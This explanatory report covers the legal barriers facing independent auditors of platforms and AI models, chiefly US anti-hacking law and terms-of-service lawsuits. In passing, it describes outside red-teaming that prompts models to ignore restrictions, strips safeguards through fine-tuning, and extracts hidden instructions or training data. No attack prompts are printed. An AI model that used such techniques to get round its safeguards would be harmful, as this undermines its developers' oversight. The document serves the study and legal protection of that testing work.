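# Legal and access barriers facing independent AI auditors, from online platforms to frontier models

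## What independent auditors do and what they need from the companies they test

An independent AI auditor is a person or group that tests an automated system without being employed, chosen or paid by the company that runs it. Academics, journalists, civil-rights groups and non-profits do this work. They began with online platforms such as search engines, social networks and housing sites, where software decides what each user sees. More recently they have turned to generative AI, including frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In both cases, the auditor depends on the company for access to the system, and a company that dislikes the test can often sue the auditor, suspend their account or cut off their access to data.

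### Who counts as independent

Most definitions classify auditors by whether they have a contract with the company they test. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a review that included 341 academic audit studies, calls auditors internal if they have such a contract and external if they don't. By this definition, even the "independent auditors" that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires for large platforms are internal, because the platforms hire them. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field with 152 respondents, divides auditors into first parties (the company's own staff), second parties (its contractors) and third parties (those with no contract with it).

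The more independent auditors are, the less access they have. A company's own team can examine the code and the data, but it rarely publishes what it finds. Sasha Costanza-Chock, one of the survey's researchers, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased. Could auditors lend a hand?* that the third parties who do publish have the least access, while contractors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, hired a consultancy to audit its product, put the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement, and was then criticized for misrepresenting the results. A competitor, pymetrics, published its audit in full but marketed it as a "third-party audit", although pymetrics had paid for the work and several of its employees were co-authors.

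That quarrel was partly about terminology, which remains unsettled. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) note that people disagree about whether a hired consultant counts as a third party. They add that investigations by journalists and academics, however influential, do not conventionally count as audits. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) is also strict, reserving the term "audit" for examinations in which the auditor has formal access. One reason for this is that an audit that ends in a pass or a fail needs evidence that an outsider usually cannot get. But a definition that depends on the company's cooperation would exclude some of the most consequential tests of the past decade, including the Facebook studies described below.

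An independent auditor has no tie to the company. An invited evaluator is an outside body that tests a system on terms agreed with the company. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes invited evaluation. The institute is a British government body, so the companies do not pay its staff, but it can test models before release only because the companies give it access. A company's own red team, meaning staff who try to make a system fail or misbehave to find its flaws, belongs to neither group.

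### How outsiders test a system

Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the basic method, the audit study, in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a typical study, two applicants who are alike in everything but race approach the same landlord or employer, or researchers send out two equivalent résumés under names that suggest different races, such as Emily and Lakisha. Over enough trials, the difference in treatment measures the discrimination.

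Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed auditing internet platforms in the same way, but recognized that this would be harder. The housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, so no single landlord had much at stake, but an audit of "search engines" is in practice an audit of Google. They expected platform audits to meet "organized and powerful corporate opposition", particularly from companies guilty of wrongdoing.

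The simplest technique is scraping, in which a script automatically requests one page of a website after another and stores what comes back. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used scraping to count the 76,897 micro-genres into which Netflix sorted its films. Some platforms also offer a programming interface, or API, which lets a researcher's program request data directly. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, notes that this is easier to automate than scraping, though the researcher gets only what the platform chooses to provide. Both techniques are good for describing what is on a site but less useful for identifying causes, because the researcher has not varied anything at random.

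Auditors can run experiments using tester accounts, also known as sock puppets. A researcher opens accounts with invented details, varying only one trait, such as race or gender. A program then takes the same steps with each account, and the researcher compares what the site shows them. *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets* (Asplund, Eslami and colleagues, 2020) used such accounts to audit housing sites. The method depends on false account details, which give the platform grounds for complaint.

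Researchers can also ask users to install a browser extension, a small program that copies what a platform shows them and sends it to the researchers. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives several examples of users sharing data. New York University's Ad Observatory collected political ads from Facebook users this way, and the Citizen Browser Project built a whole browser through which people could share their Facebook and YouTube feeds. Donated data come from real people's use of a platform, which a tester account can only imitate. But if few members of a minority volunteer, the data will reveal little about how the platform treats that minority.

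To test a generative model, an auditor writes prompts, sends them through an ordinary account or an API, and records the answers. Much of this work is red teaming by outsiders. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that by early 2024 this testing had exposed safety weaknesses in less widely used languages, many ways of prompting a model to ignore its restrictions, and ways to remove a model's safeguards through the developer's own customization service.

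### What outsiders found on Facebook

In October 2016, ProPublica reporters bought an ad in Facebook's housing categories. They targeted people looking for a home and excluded users to whom Facebook had assigned a Black, Asian-American or Hispanic "ethnic affinity" based on the pages and posts they had liked. ProPublica's *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* reports that Facebook approved the ad within 15 minutes. US law forbids housing ads that express a racial preference. The ad was not for housing, as ProPublica later clarified, so the test exposed a missing safeguard rather than a landlord breaking the law. Facebook promised to bar such targeting, but when the reporters tried again a year later, housing advertisers could still exclude users by race, according to Inman's *Facebook's reportedly still allowing discriminatory housing ads* (2017).

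In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested whether Facebook's own system for choosing who sees an ad discriminates even when the advertiser excludes nobody. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads, as any paying customer could, and gave competing job ads identical target audiences. Their ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was up to 90% male and 72% white. Ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black.

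To test whether users' clicks had caused the skew, the researchers ran ads whose pictures were more than 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but software could read the image. Delivery still differed according to the hidden picture, which suggests that Facebook was automatically judging who would find the ad relevant. Without inside access, the team had to devise a way to estimate the race of an ad's audience, which Facebook does not report. Their findings also covered only their own ads, not housing or job ads in general.

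The 2016 investigation began nearly three years of scrutiny that led the US housing department to sue Facebook in March 2019. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that its delivery system discriminated. The study by Ali and colleagues, which appeared within weeks, provided some evidence of such discrimination.

### What changes with generative AI

Nobody needed Facebook's permission to buy those ads, and scraping public web pages may not require an account. AI models are more closed. Longpre and colleagues point out that prominent models require an account, unlike search engines, and that their outputs are not publicly visible, unlike many social media posts. This gives developers more control over who can study their systems.

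Auditors need an account, so the company can end a project by revoking access. Chatbot conversations are private, so auditors cannot collect what a chatbot told other people. Unless volunteers donate their conversations, auditors see only the answers to their own prompts and have to guess what a real tenant or patient would ask.

A developer can also update or retire a model without notice while customers go on using the same product. An auditor who gets a better answer in June than in March may not know whether the company fixed a fault or introduced a different model, or whether the answer varied by chance, since a chatbot can respond differently to the same prompt. Researchers therefore want continued access to a fixed version of the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly argues that new tools and product features keep changing whole systems, so a test at a single moment quickly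 goes out of date. Refusals are also hard to interpret, because an outside auditor may be unable to tell whether a filter caught the prompt, the model declined, or the user interface cut the answer short.

Open-weight models are a partial exception. Their developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so researchers can run a copy on their own machines. The copy stays the same, and researchers don't need an account that the developer could suspend. Longpre and colleagues found that this made Meta's Llama models popular with testers. Open weights don't help researchers who want to study the outputs millions of people are getting from a closed product today.

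### Four needs

An independent auditor needs freedom from legal threats, a working account, deep enough access, and freedom to publish. A company can grant any one of these and withhold the rest.

Legal threats can have a chilling effect even without a court judgment, when people don't do or publish research because they fear the consequences. In the United States, much of the worry concerns the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main federal law against unauthorized access to computers. The ACLU brief cites a survey of 167 academics and researchers that found researchers had diverted, stalled or cancelled more than 100 studies of the social network X. Over half of those interviewed mentioned fearing that X would sue them over their findings or data.

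A company that promises not to sue a researcher could still suspend the researcher's account. Proposals for safe harbors, which are promises to protect researchers who follow set rules, therefore usually cover suspension separately. Losing an account can disrupt more than the study that led to the suspension, because the researcher's other projects may rely on the same access.

The depth of access auditors need is harder to specify because it depends on the question. Sending prompts and reading replies, known as black-box access, can establish that a model gives discriminatory advice. If prompts fail to make a model do something dangerous, that is much weaker evidence that it cannot, because a better prompt might have succeeded. The AI Security Institute says it needs a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off other safeguards,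 and the means to train the model further. It also wants technical discussions with company staff, enough time to test before release, and guarantees that the company will not log its tests. Ordinary paying customers get few of these forms of access and support.

Greater depth often makes the fourth need harder to meet. Developers usually share non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, and *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting work. Independent auditors have signed no such contract, but without clear rules on disclosure, some share sensitive findings only with close colleagues or withhold them. Sandvig and colleagues noted that some scholarly associations expect internet researchers to obey platforms' terms of service, which could prevent academics from publishing a study that broke them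 in some venues.

### An invented case

Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a popular chatbot gives different housing advice to different people. She has no agreement with the company and pays for an ordinary account. She writes a script that sends 10,000 prompts, most of them in matched pairs. Both prompts in a pair give the same income and city and ask the same question about where to rent, and only the tenant's name or family background changes. This follows the design of the 1970s housing audits, with a chatbot in place of the landlord. She repeats each pair many times because answers vary from one run to the next, so the total is high.

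In the remaining prompts, she asks for things that the company's usage policy forbids. This policy is the part of the terms that lists prohibited uses and outputs. For example, she asks for a rental ad worded to put off members of one religion, and for insults aimed at tenants of a particular ethnicity. She has no use for the text itself, but she has to try to make the safeguards fail to count how often they do.

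The company suspends her account. She opens a second one with a different email address, repeats a sample of the prompts to check that the results hold, and publishes her findings.

A civil-rights tester would recognize nearly all of this as normal practice. But the company's monitoring system would detect thousands of automated requests, some for bigoted material, and could not easily distinguish the researcher from someone who meant to use the output. Using a second account is probably the hardest step to defend, because the company had already shown that it wanted her to stop.

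## When testing a website or a model counts as hacking

Besides closing the researcher's accounts, the company in the invented case could accuse her of hacking. In the United States, that accusation would rest mainly on the CFAA, which expanded a narrower law from 1984. Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, link the CFAA's penalties to *War Games*, a film about a teenager who gets into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. In a 1984 report, House lawmakers compared the offense to "breaking and entering". An auditor who logs in with a valid account and asks awkward questions has little in common with a burglar, but for decades no lawyer could promise her that a court would agree.

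### What the statute forbids

People violate the CFAA provision that matters most to auditors if they get information from a protected computer by deliberately using it "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Courts treat nearly any machine connected to the internet as "protected", including the servers behind a job site or a chatbot.

The statute does not define "authorization". Courts mostly give it the ordinary meaning of permission, so people act without authorization if they have no permission to use the computer at all. Under the statute's definition, people exceed authorized access when they enter a computer with permission and use that access to obtain or alter information they are "not entitled" to obtain or alter. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has described the first phrase as covering outside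 hackers and the second as covering inside hackers.

A separate provision punishes anyone who knowingly sends a program, code or command to a computer and intentionally damages it. An auditor might worry about this if her script could overload a small website, but asking a chatbot questions doesn't normally impair the system.

Companies can sue under the CFAA as well as complain to the police. According to the law firm Cooley's note *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorization or in excess of it, and thereby obtained information. The company must also show that this cost it at least $5,000 within one year.

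That threshold makes it harder to sue an auditor, though how much harder is uncertain. The statute defines loss broadly, to include the cost of responding to an offense and assessing the damage. But as Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (2024) point out in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, the Supreme Court has indicated that the loss must come from technological harm. Bad publicity after a critical audit should therefore not count. A company might still argue that its engineers spent weeks tracing the auditor's traffic, which could easily cost more than $5,000.

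Prosecutors can bring a misdemeanor charge without proving any such loss. According to Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, information worth more than $5,000 is likely to turn the charge into a felony. A researcher's hope of helping the public is no defense to either charge, because courts ask whether the defendant meant to access the computer, whatever the reason. Calo and colleagues note that the CFAA has no exception for research.

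### Permission or gate

Most of the argument over the CFAA concerns what makes access unauthorized, and judges have read the statute in two ways.

On one reading, authorization means the owner's permission, subject to any conditions the owner sets. A website can admit users on condition that they give their real names, just as a shop can admit customers on condition that they take no photographs. Anyone who breaks the condition no longer has permission. This reading lets a company use criminal law to enforce its terms of service, the contract it sets for its users.

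The rival reading treats authorization as a technical barrier, such as a password prompt. People whose credentials let them in are authorized, even if they then do things the owner has forbidden. Only someone who bypasses the barrier, or gets into a locked area beyond it, commits the offense.

Until 2021, whether testing a system against its terms counted as hacking depended on where in the country the case arose. Four federal appeals courts had held employees liable for using their work access for forbidden purposes, while others, including the Ninth Circuit, had refused to. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) describes how the broader reading also let websites bring civil claims under the CFAA against anyone who broke their terms. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar and colleagues (2020) warned that merely testing a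 system in a way its terms prohibited could count as exceeding authorized access.

### Fake job seekers

Platform auditors got their most direct answer about whether testing counts as hacking from a lawsuit against the US government. Christian Sandvig, who had led the 2014 proposal to audit internet platforms, filed it in June 2016 with three other academics and a journalism non-profit. None of them had been charged, but they argued that the threat of prosecution violated their right to free speech.

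Two of the academics, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove of Northeastern University, were still in the case when it ended. They wanted to know whether hiring websites rank candidates differently by race, gender or age. They planned to create fictitious job seekers, post fictitious jobs, and compare how each site ranked the candidates for employers. They named LinkedIn, Monster, Glassdoor and Entelo as possible targets. They would label every profile and posting as fake so that no real applicant wasted time on it, and would pay any fee the site charged. The fake profiles and postings would still break the sites' rules against false information.

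The government replied that the researchers had no reason to fear prosecution. But the head of the Justice Department's computer crime section testified that a prosecution on similar facts was not "impossible", and Mislove testified that he worried about exposing his students to criminal charges.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia adopted the gate reading. Judge John Bates held that a user accesses a computer without authorization only by bypassing an "authentication gate", a barrier, such as a password, that checks the user's right to enter. Wilson and Mislove would log in with their own accounts' usernames and passwords, so they would not bypass a gate. For similar reasons, the judge held that lying to a public website in breach of its terms does not exceed authorized access.

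Bates reasoned that terms of service give poor warning of what is a crime, because they are long, can change, and few people read them. If breaking them were criminal, he argued, every website owner could write criminal law. He also noted that courts are supposed to read ambiguous criminal statutes narrowly, particularly if the broader reading might violate the Constitution.

The ruling strongly favors auditors, but it comes from a trial court, so judges elsewhere can disagree. Because Bates found that the research would be legal, he dismissed the case without deciding whether the First Amendment protects such research. He added that breaking a website's terms might still have consequences under civil law. He left open two situations that auditors encounter. Wilson had once used borrowed business information to get past a check on CareerBuilder, and Bates did not say whether using a real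 company's details that way would be a crime. He also did not decide what happens after a website sends a particular user a letter telling them to stay away.

### A policeman and a license plate

The Supreme Court took up the statute the following year in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police officer, could lawfully search a license plate database for police work. He took money to search it for a man cooperating with the FBI, and a jury convicted him of exceeding his authorized access.

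In June 2021 the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that people exceed authorized access when they obtain information from areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as files, folders or databases. Van Buren was entitled to look up license plates, so his corrupt motive did not matter under the CFAA. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a user either can or cannot access the system or the relevant part of it. It worried that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people who use a work computer for something personal.

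If a hiring site lets any registered user see how it ranks candidates, an auditor with an account who looks at the ranking to expose discrimination is doing what the site permits. Her purpose is irrelevant, even if the site objects to it.

The justices left open, however, whether a contract or policy can close a gate, or only a technical barrier can. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) concludes that *Van Buren* eased researchers' worries about the CFAA without removing them. A company could still try to word its terms as limits on who may enter a system, or which parts of it they may enter, rather than as rules about what they may do inside. The Supreme Court has not rejected this approach, although the judge in *Sandvig* did.

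### After the company says no

Companies that object to an audit usually write to the auditor before going to court. Two Ninth Circuit cases bear on whether such a letter can turn lawful access into hacking, and they are hard to reconcile.

Power Ventures ran a website that let people manage several social network accounts in one place. With its users' consent, it used their Facebook accounts to send promotional messages. Facebook sent a letter demanding that it stop and then blocked its internet addresses, but Power Ventures carried on from different ones. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held the company liable. The judges said that breaking a website's terms, "without more", does not violate the CFAA, but that continuing after the owner has explicitly revoked permission does. Power Ventures could arguably rely on the permission of Facebook's users until it received the letter, but that permission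 was not enough afterward.

In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, hiQ copied LinkedIn profiles that anyone could read without logging in and used them to sell employers information about their own staff. LinkedIn sent a cease-and-desist letter, and hiQ went to court to keep its access. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ in 2019 and again in 2022, after the Supreme Court had told the lower court to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*. The judges reasoned that access can be "without authorization" only where users ordinarily need permission. Because no one needs permission to view a public page, there was no permission for LinkedIn to revoke.

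hiQ had the better of the argument over hacking but lost on its contract with LinkedIn. In November 2022, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The next month, hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) recounts.

The two rulings leave people who audit AI models at greater legal risk than people who audit websites. Much of what a platform auditor collects is visible to anyone with a browser, and in the Ninth Circuit, reading it probably doesn't become a crime when the platform sends a cease-and-desist letter. Most chatbots require an account, which makes auditing them more like *Power Ventures*, where the owner had granted permission and could revoke it.

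### Amazon v. Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit returned to the question in 2026, in a case about Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can carry out tasks on websites. If a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next. Only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon.

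Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow this. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognize and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. In March 2026, a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon's site while the case went on.

In a brief filed in April, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute warned that Amazon's position endangered research, because journalists and academics increasingly use tools that work in much the same way as the shopping tool in the case. Under that position, they argued, platforms could stop users from donating their own data to researchers, even though the users are entitled to see it and want to share it. Platforms could also restrict the study of public information merely because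 the person viewing it was logged in. And if a cease-and-desist letter is enough to make access criminal, a platform could send one to a researcher it suspects is about to find illegal discrimination. Courts read the CFAA's prohibitions the same way in civil and criminal cases, so a victory for Amazon would also have widened the scope of the crime.

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win its CFAA claim because Perplexity probably had not "accessed" Amazon's computers. The court reasoned that accessing a computer means entering it, and that the user had done this rather than Perplexity. The judges wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and added that Amazon's theory might expose ordinary users to criminal liability for browsing with an AI tool.

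That reasoning let the court distinguish *Power Ventures* without overruling it. Power Ventures had itself caused messages to go out on Facebook, and the judges in that case assumed that it had accessed Facebook's servers and considered only whether it had permission. The 2026 panel found the case before it closer to one involving BrandTotal, whose browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to a user's computer. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomed the result but noted that it was not the outright reversal of *Power Ventures* that some had hoped for.

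The court kept its ruling narrow, saying that it was not creating a legal regime for AI agents and that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists questions the judges did not need to decide, including whether Perplexity had authorization and whether Amazon had lost $5,000. A developer that controls its agent more closely, or whose own servers contact the website, might also fare differently. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. On September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the lawsuit went back to the trial court.

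How much the ruling helps auditors depends on how they collect their data. It should help someone who builds a browser extension and gives it to volunteers, as New York University's Ad Observatory did, because the volunteers are the ones who access the platform. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) says that CFAA risk often comes up when it advises programmers who only make such tools. But a researcher who runs a script from her own account is accessing the computer herself, and the judges did not address whether someone in her position has authorization. In a comment published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asked where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users if Perplexity itself is not liable. The ACLU's concern about letters also remains, because the court did not have to decide what Amazon's warning meant.

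### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

Criminal charges are now less likely than the text of the statute suggests. In May 2022 the Justice Department announced that federal prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, design their work to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make such products safer. The department also said that some common breaches of website rules would not justify federal charges on their own. One example was creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, which is nearly the same conduct that Wilson and Mislove had gone to court about.

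The policy binds only federal prosecutors. A company can still sue a researcher whom the Justice Department would not charge, and state prosecutors can use state anti-hacking laws. It is also only a policy, and Albert and colleagues warn that it "could change tomorrow". Even so, *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* judged in 2025 that the risk of federal prosecution had eased.

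The protection for security research defines research in a way that fits AI audits badly. A security flaw is ordinarily something that lets an attacker read, change or disable what they shouldn't. A chatbot that steers tenants with foreign-sounding names to worse neighborhoods has no such flaw, since it may be working exactly as built and does harm without anyone breaking in. A prosecutor might well treat a discrimination test leniently, and the remark about fictional accounts suggests this, but the protection doesn't guarantee it. Tests of a model's safeguards fit the definition better, because a safeguard that can be made to fail resembles a security flaw. Even so, persuading a model to write a slur is quite different from finding a vulnerability in a bank's software.

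### Can a prompt be a break-in?

Everything so far concerns whether a person may use a system. In red teaming, the tester has an account and may send prompts, but designs some of them to make the model produce output that its developer has tried to prevent. Lawyers and engineers often call this prompt injection. Scholars disagree about whether it is hacking.

Kilovaty, a law professor, argues that knowingly getting round a generative AI system's restrictions counts as hacking, because the system has code that separates permitted content from forbidden content and the user has bypassed that barrier. He compares it to an old attack on databases, in which someone types a specially written command into an ordinary search box to retrieve records they should not see. Lawyers generally accept that this is illegal, even though the attacker only typed into a box open to the public. Kilovaty thinks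 the same reasoning applies when a model composes its answer on the spot, since the user still obtains information from a protected computer. A carefully engineered prompt is also good evidence that the user acted intentionally.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* takes the opposite position. It argues that, after *Van Buren*, misusing a site you may lawfully access doesn't violate the anti-hacking law unless you hack your way into something you may not access. On this view, a paying customer who asks for something forbidden is in the same position as the policeman who ran the license plate.

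Albert and colleagues give the fullest analysis, and they don't side with either position. They argue that a user who has no right to use the model at all, for instance because she got past someone else's login, would almost certainly violate the CFAA by retrieving information from it, even if she wanted to improve the model's security. For someone with an ordinary account, the outcome depends on what counts as a separate "area" of an AI system.

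This is hard to say for a chatbot, because its parts are not clearly separated. A user's prompt typically passes through a filter, and the system then combines it with the developer's hidden instructions. The model's reply passes through another filter before it reaches the user. A court could treat the text box, the hidden instructions and the model as separate areas, or it could treat them all as a single system that the user has permission to use.

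Passages in *Van Buren* support both views. In some, the justices describe exceeding authorized access as entering a part of the computer where the user may not go. Someone who sends a clever prompt doesn't enter anything. Albert and colleagues compare her to a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret, which may be wrong but is not breaking and entering. Elsewhere the justices speak of obtaining information in areas that are off limits, without suggesting that the user must go there. A prompt that extracts confidential training data might fit that description. Albert and colleagues conclude that the case for liability is plausible but not definitive.

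Calo and colleagues had reached a similar impasse six years earlier, before chatbots were common, when they asked whether the law treats tricking a machine as equivalent to breaking into it. One of their examples was a medical model that recommends drug doses. A malicious employee who is authorized to use the model sends it a long series of queries and reconstructs the patient records it was trained on. He has obtained private data, yet he only "queried the model in surprising way". They also discuss a real case, *United States v. Kane*, in which a gambler discovered that he could make a video poker machine register a win by pressing its buttons in a certain order. The court declined to apply the CFAA because he had not circumvented any security.

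The gambler's case is a useful precedent for testers, but judges may be less lenient when the stakes are higher. Calo and colleagues observe that courts have stretched the CFAA most readily in cases involving public safety, such as one in which a man jammed the radio system that police and emergency services relied on. A prosecutor would be more tempted to bring a case over a prompt that produces working malicious code than over one that produces a rude poem. Calo and colleagues also ask whether wearing makeup to defeat facial recognition is hacking if deceiving a driverless car's camera with an altered road sign is. Both send a misleading signal to a machine, so it is hard to decide where to draw the line.

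Kilovaty accepts that his view has a weak point here. He cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's distinction between a "real barrier", which it is a crime to bypass, and a mere "speed bump", which it is not. A password either matches or it doesn't, but a model's refusal is probabilistic. The model may decline a request one day and grant the same request the next, or grant it when the user rewords it politely. Customers get past refusals by accident every day, which makes it hard to call a refusal a real barrier.

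The argument for liability therefore seems much stronger for tests that extract hidden instructions or training data than for tests that prompt a model to write an insult or a discriminatory advertisement. The instructions and data already exist, and the developer keeps them from users, so it is natural to call them off limits. The Court in *Van Buren* referred to information located in particular areas of a computer, a description that is hard to apply to text the model has not yet written. Kilovaty would answer that this makes no difference, but that position requires a broader reading of a criminal statute than courts have lately favored. The Ninth Circuit likewise refused to adopt Amazon's theory, which it considered a novel interpretation far from the law's purpose.

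The CFAA's provisions on damage are a smaller threat to testers. They cover harm to the integrity or availability of data and systems, and Albert and colleagues show that courts have generally not treated merely disclosing information as damage. A test that corrupted the service or made it unavailable to other customers could fall under these provisions.

This uncertainty matters in practice because companies have an incentive to use it. In February 2024, OpenAI told a court that *The New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT, meaning that the newspaper had used deceptive prompts to make the model reproduce its articles. OpenAI was defending itself against a copyright claim, not suing under the CFAA. Still, a graduate student who received a letter accusing her of hacking might reasonably abandon her project, and no judge would consider whether the accusation was correct. Albert and colleagues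 want Congress to amend the CFAA to limit the liability of good-faith researchers.

### The invented researcher under the CFAA

The housing researcher did several things that the company disliked, and the CFAA treats them differently.

Any paying customer could have asked the matched questions she asked about where to rent. Under *Van Buren*, her purpose doesn't matter, and under *Sandvig*, neither does her use of invented tenants. If the terms of service forbid automated use, her script violated them, but that should not amount to hacking. *Amazon v. Perplexity* adds little, since she was the user and clearly accessed the company's computers.

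The forbidden prompts carry more legal risk, though probably not much. The model wrote the rental ad and the insults from scratch, and the auditor did not try to extract the developer's hidden instructions or anyone's data. To win on this point, the company would have to persuade a court that a model's refusal is an access barrier and that a newly written insult is information protected by that barrier.

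Her second account is a serious problem because she knew that the company had suspended the first. A court that followed *Power Ventures* could find that the company had revoked her permission and that all her access afterwards was without authorization. *hiQ* would not protect her, because it concerned pages that anyone can see without an account.

She would have some arguments in her defense. The company offers accounts to anyone who signs up, and it gave her one. She logged in with the password to her own account, as Wilson and Mislove had planned to do. She could also argue that an automated suspension notice is less explicit than a lawyer's letter telling a named person to stay away. These arguments are reasonable, but *Sandvig* expressly did not cover users whom a website had told to leave, and a judge could plausibly find her conduct closer to evasion than to research. Her position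 would have been stronger if she had appealed the suspension or asked a colleague with an unrelated account to check the results independently.

The company would also have to show the $5,000 loss. It could not include the embarrassment of her published findings, but it might include the hours staff spent investigating her second account, if a court accepted those as a technological harm. The Justice Department's policy protects people who look for security flaws, and she was mainly looking for discrimination, but a prosecution still seems very unlikely. The company's lawyers would probably find a contract claim easier to prove.

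### The British comparison

The United Kingdom's main anti-hacking law, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, is simpler than the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and in some respects harsher. A person commits an offense by making a computer perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. Access is unauthorized if the person has no right to control access of that kind and no consent from someone who does. The basic offense carries up to two years in prison and does not require any damage or financial loss. The Act is purely criminal, however, so companies cannot sue auditors under it as they can under the CFAA.

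Because the test is consent, British law looks more like the permission reading than the gate reading. An auditor who returned after a ban would struggle to claim she believed she had the company's consent. The Act also has no defense for public-interest research, though security firms have campaigned for one for years. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, if they follow certain safeguards. Such a defense would go further than the American policy, because it would come from Parliament and courts would have to apply it. But if it covered only vulnerabilities, someone testing a chatbot for racial bias would again have to argue that bias is a vulnerability.

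## When breaking the terms of service brings a lawsuit or a ban

A company that cannot prove hacking can still sue for breach of contract, as LinkedIn successfully did against hiQ. Nobody goes to prison for breaking a contract, but contract claims in the United States come under state law, so rulings on authorized access under the CFAA do not settle them. The company has to show that a contract existed, that it met its own obligations, that the researcher did not meet hers, and that the breach caused damage. Platform researchers often break the terms knowingly and describe how in their methods section, so much of the argument is about whether the terms bound them and how much damage the breach caused.

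### How a website's terms become a contract

Some sites make users click a button to accept the terms when they open an account. Others post the terms and state that anyone who uses the site agrees to them. Courts readily enforce the first kind. To enforce the second kind under California law, a company usually has to show that it displayed the terms conspicuously and that the user did something, such as ticking a box, that clearly signaled agreement.

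That protection does not cover anyone who actually knows the terms. Bright Data, a company that collects and sells public web data, once held an account on X (formerly Twitter) and said it had since closed it. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, decided in May 2024, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the terms still bound the company even if it had closed its account, because it knew they banned scraping and continued to scrape.

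This rule disadvantages conscientious researchers. Someone who reads the terms before starting a study, or discusses them with her university's lawyers, can no longer say she never noticed them. Receiving a cease-and-desist letter has the same effect.

The terms are broad. X's 2023 version forbids scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without written consent and allows searching the site only through its published interfaces.

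### What a breach costs

Damages for breach of contract are meant to give the company what it would have had if the user had kept the contract. They generally cover only losses that the parties could have foreseen when they agreed to it. In the classic English case, from 1854, a mill stood idle because its crankshaft had broken, and a carrier was a week late delivering the shaft to the builder who needed it as a model for a new one. The mill's owner could not recover his lost profits because he had never told the carrier that the mill could not run without the shaft.

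Platforms sometimes seek much larger sums from their critics by claiming that a study drove advertisers away. X made that claim against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that publishes reports on hate speech and misinformation.

### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

In February 2023, CCDH published *Toxic Twitter*, a report on ten banned accounts that Elon Musk had reinstated after buying the platform. CCDH estimated that the ten accounts would earn the company up to $19 million a year in advertising. Its researchers had collected 9,615 public tweets with SNScrape, a tool that works through Twitter's search function. For earlier publications, CCDH had used Brandwatch, a service that licenses Twitter data to marketers. According to X, CCDH accessed Brandwatch with a login that belonged to a paying subscriber, the European Climate Foundation.

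X sued CCDH in July 2023. It claimed breach of contract over the scraping, a CFAA violation over the Brandwatch login, and interference with its contract with Brandwatch. It accused CCDH of picking data selectively to make the platform look overrun with harmful content. X said at least eight advertisers had paused their spending after seeing CCDH's publications, and it estimated its losses at tens of millions of dollars or more.

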